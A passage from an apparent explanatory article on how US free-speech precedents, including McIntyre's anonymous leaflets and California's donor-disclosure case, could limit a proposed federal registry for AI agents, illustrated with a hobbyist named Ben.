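The First Amendment, which protects free speech, gives opponents of registration a stronger argument. In 1995 the Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, and held that people may campaign anonymously. In 2002 it struck down a village's rule that anyone going door to door to promote a cause had to get a permit first. The village said it wanted to prevent fraud and crime, but the judges answered that criminals could ignore the rule, pretend to be doing something else, or register under a false name. European courts have rejected the same argument about evasion each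 time claimants have raised it, because they treat it as a question of whether a measure is suitable for its aim. When a rule burdens speech, American courts ask how closely it fits its purpose, so evasion counts for more.

Courts can also strike down a register that is kept closed. California required charities to confidentially give the state the names of their biggest donors. The US Supreme Court struck down the requirement in 2021, partly because the state collected names from tens of thousands of charities but needed them in very few investigations. Officials had also published close to 2,000 of the confidential donor forms by mistake.

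Whether these cases help someone depends on what their agent does. Ben, the hobbyist in Ohio, would have little chance of convincing a court that free speech lets him buy cat food without registering. But Warner's draft would also let agents post on large platforms. If Ben had to put his name in a federal registry before his agent could publish unsigned criticism of the governor, his case would be much closer to that of McIntyre and her leaflets. Congress could avoid most of the conflict with free speech by requiring registration only for agents that buy, sell or move money.
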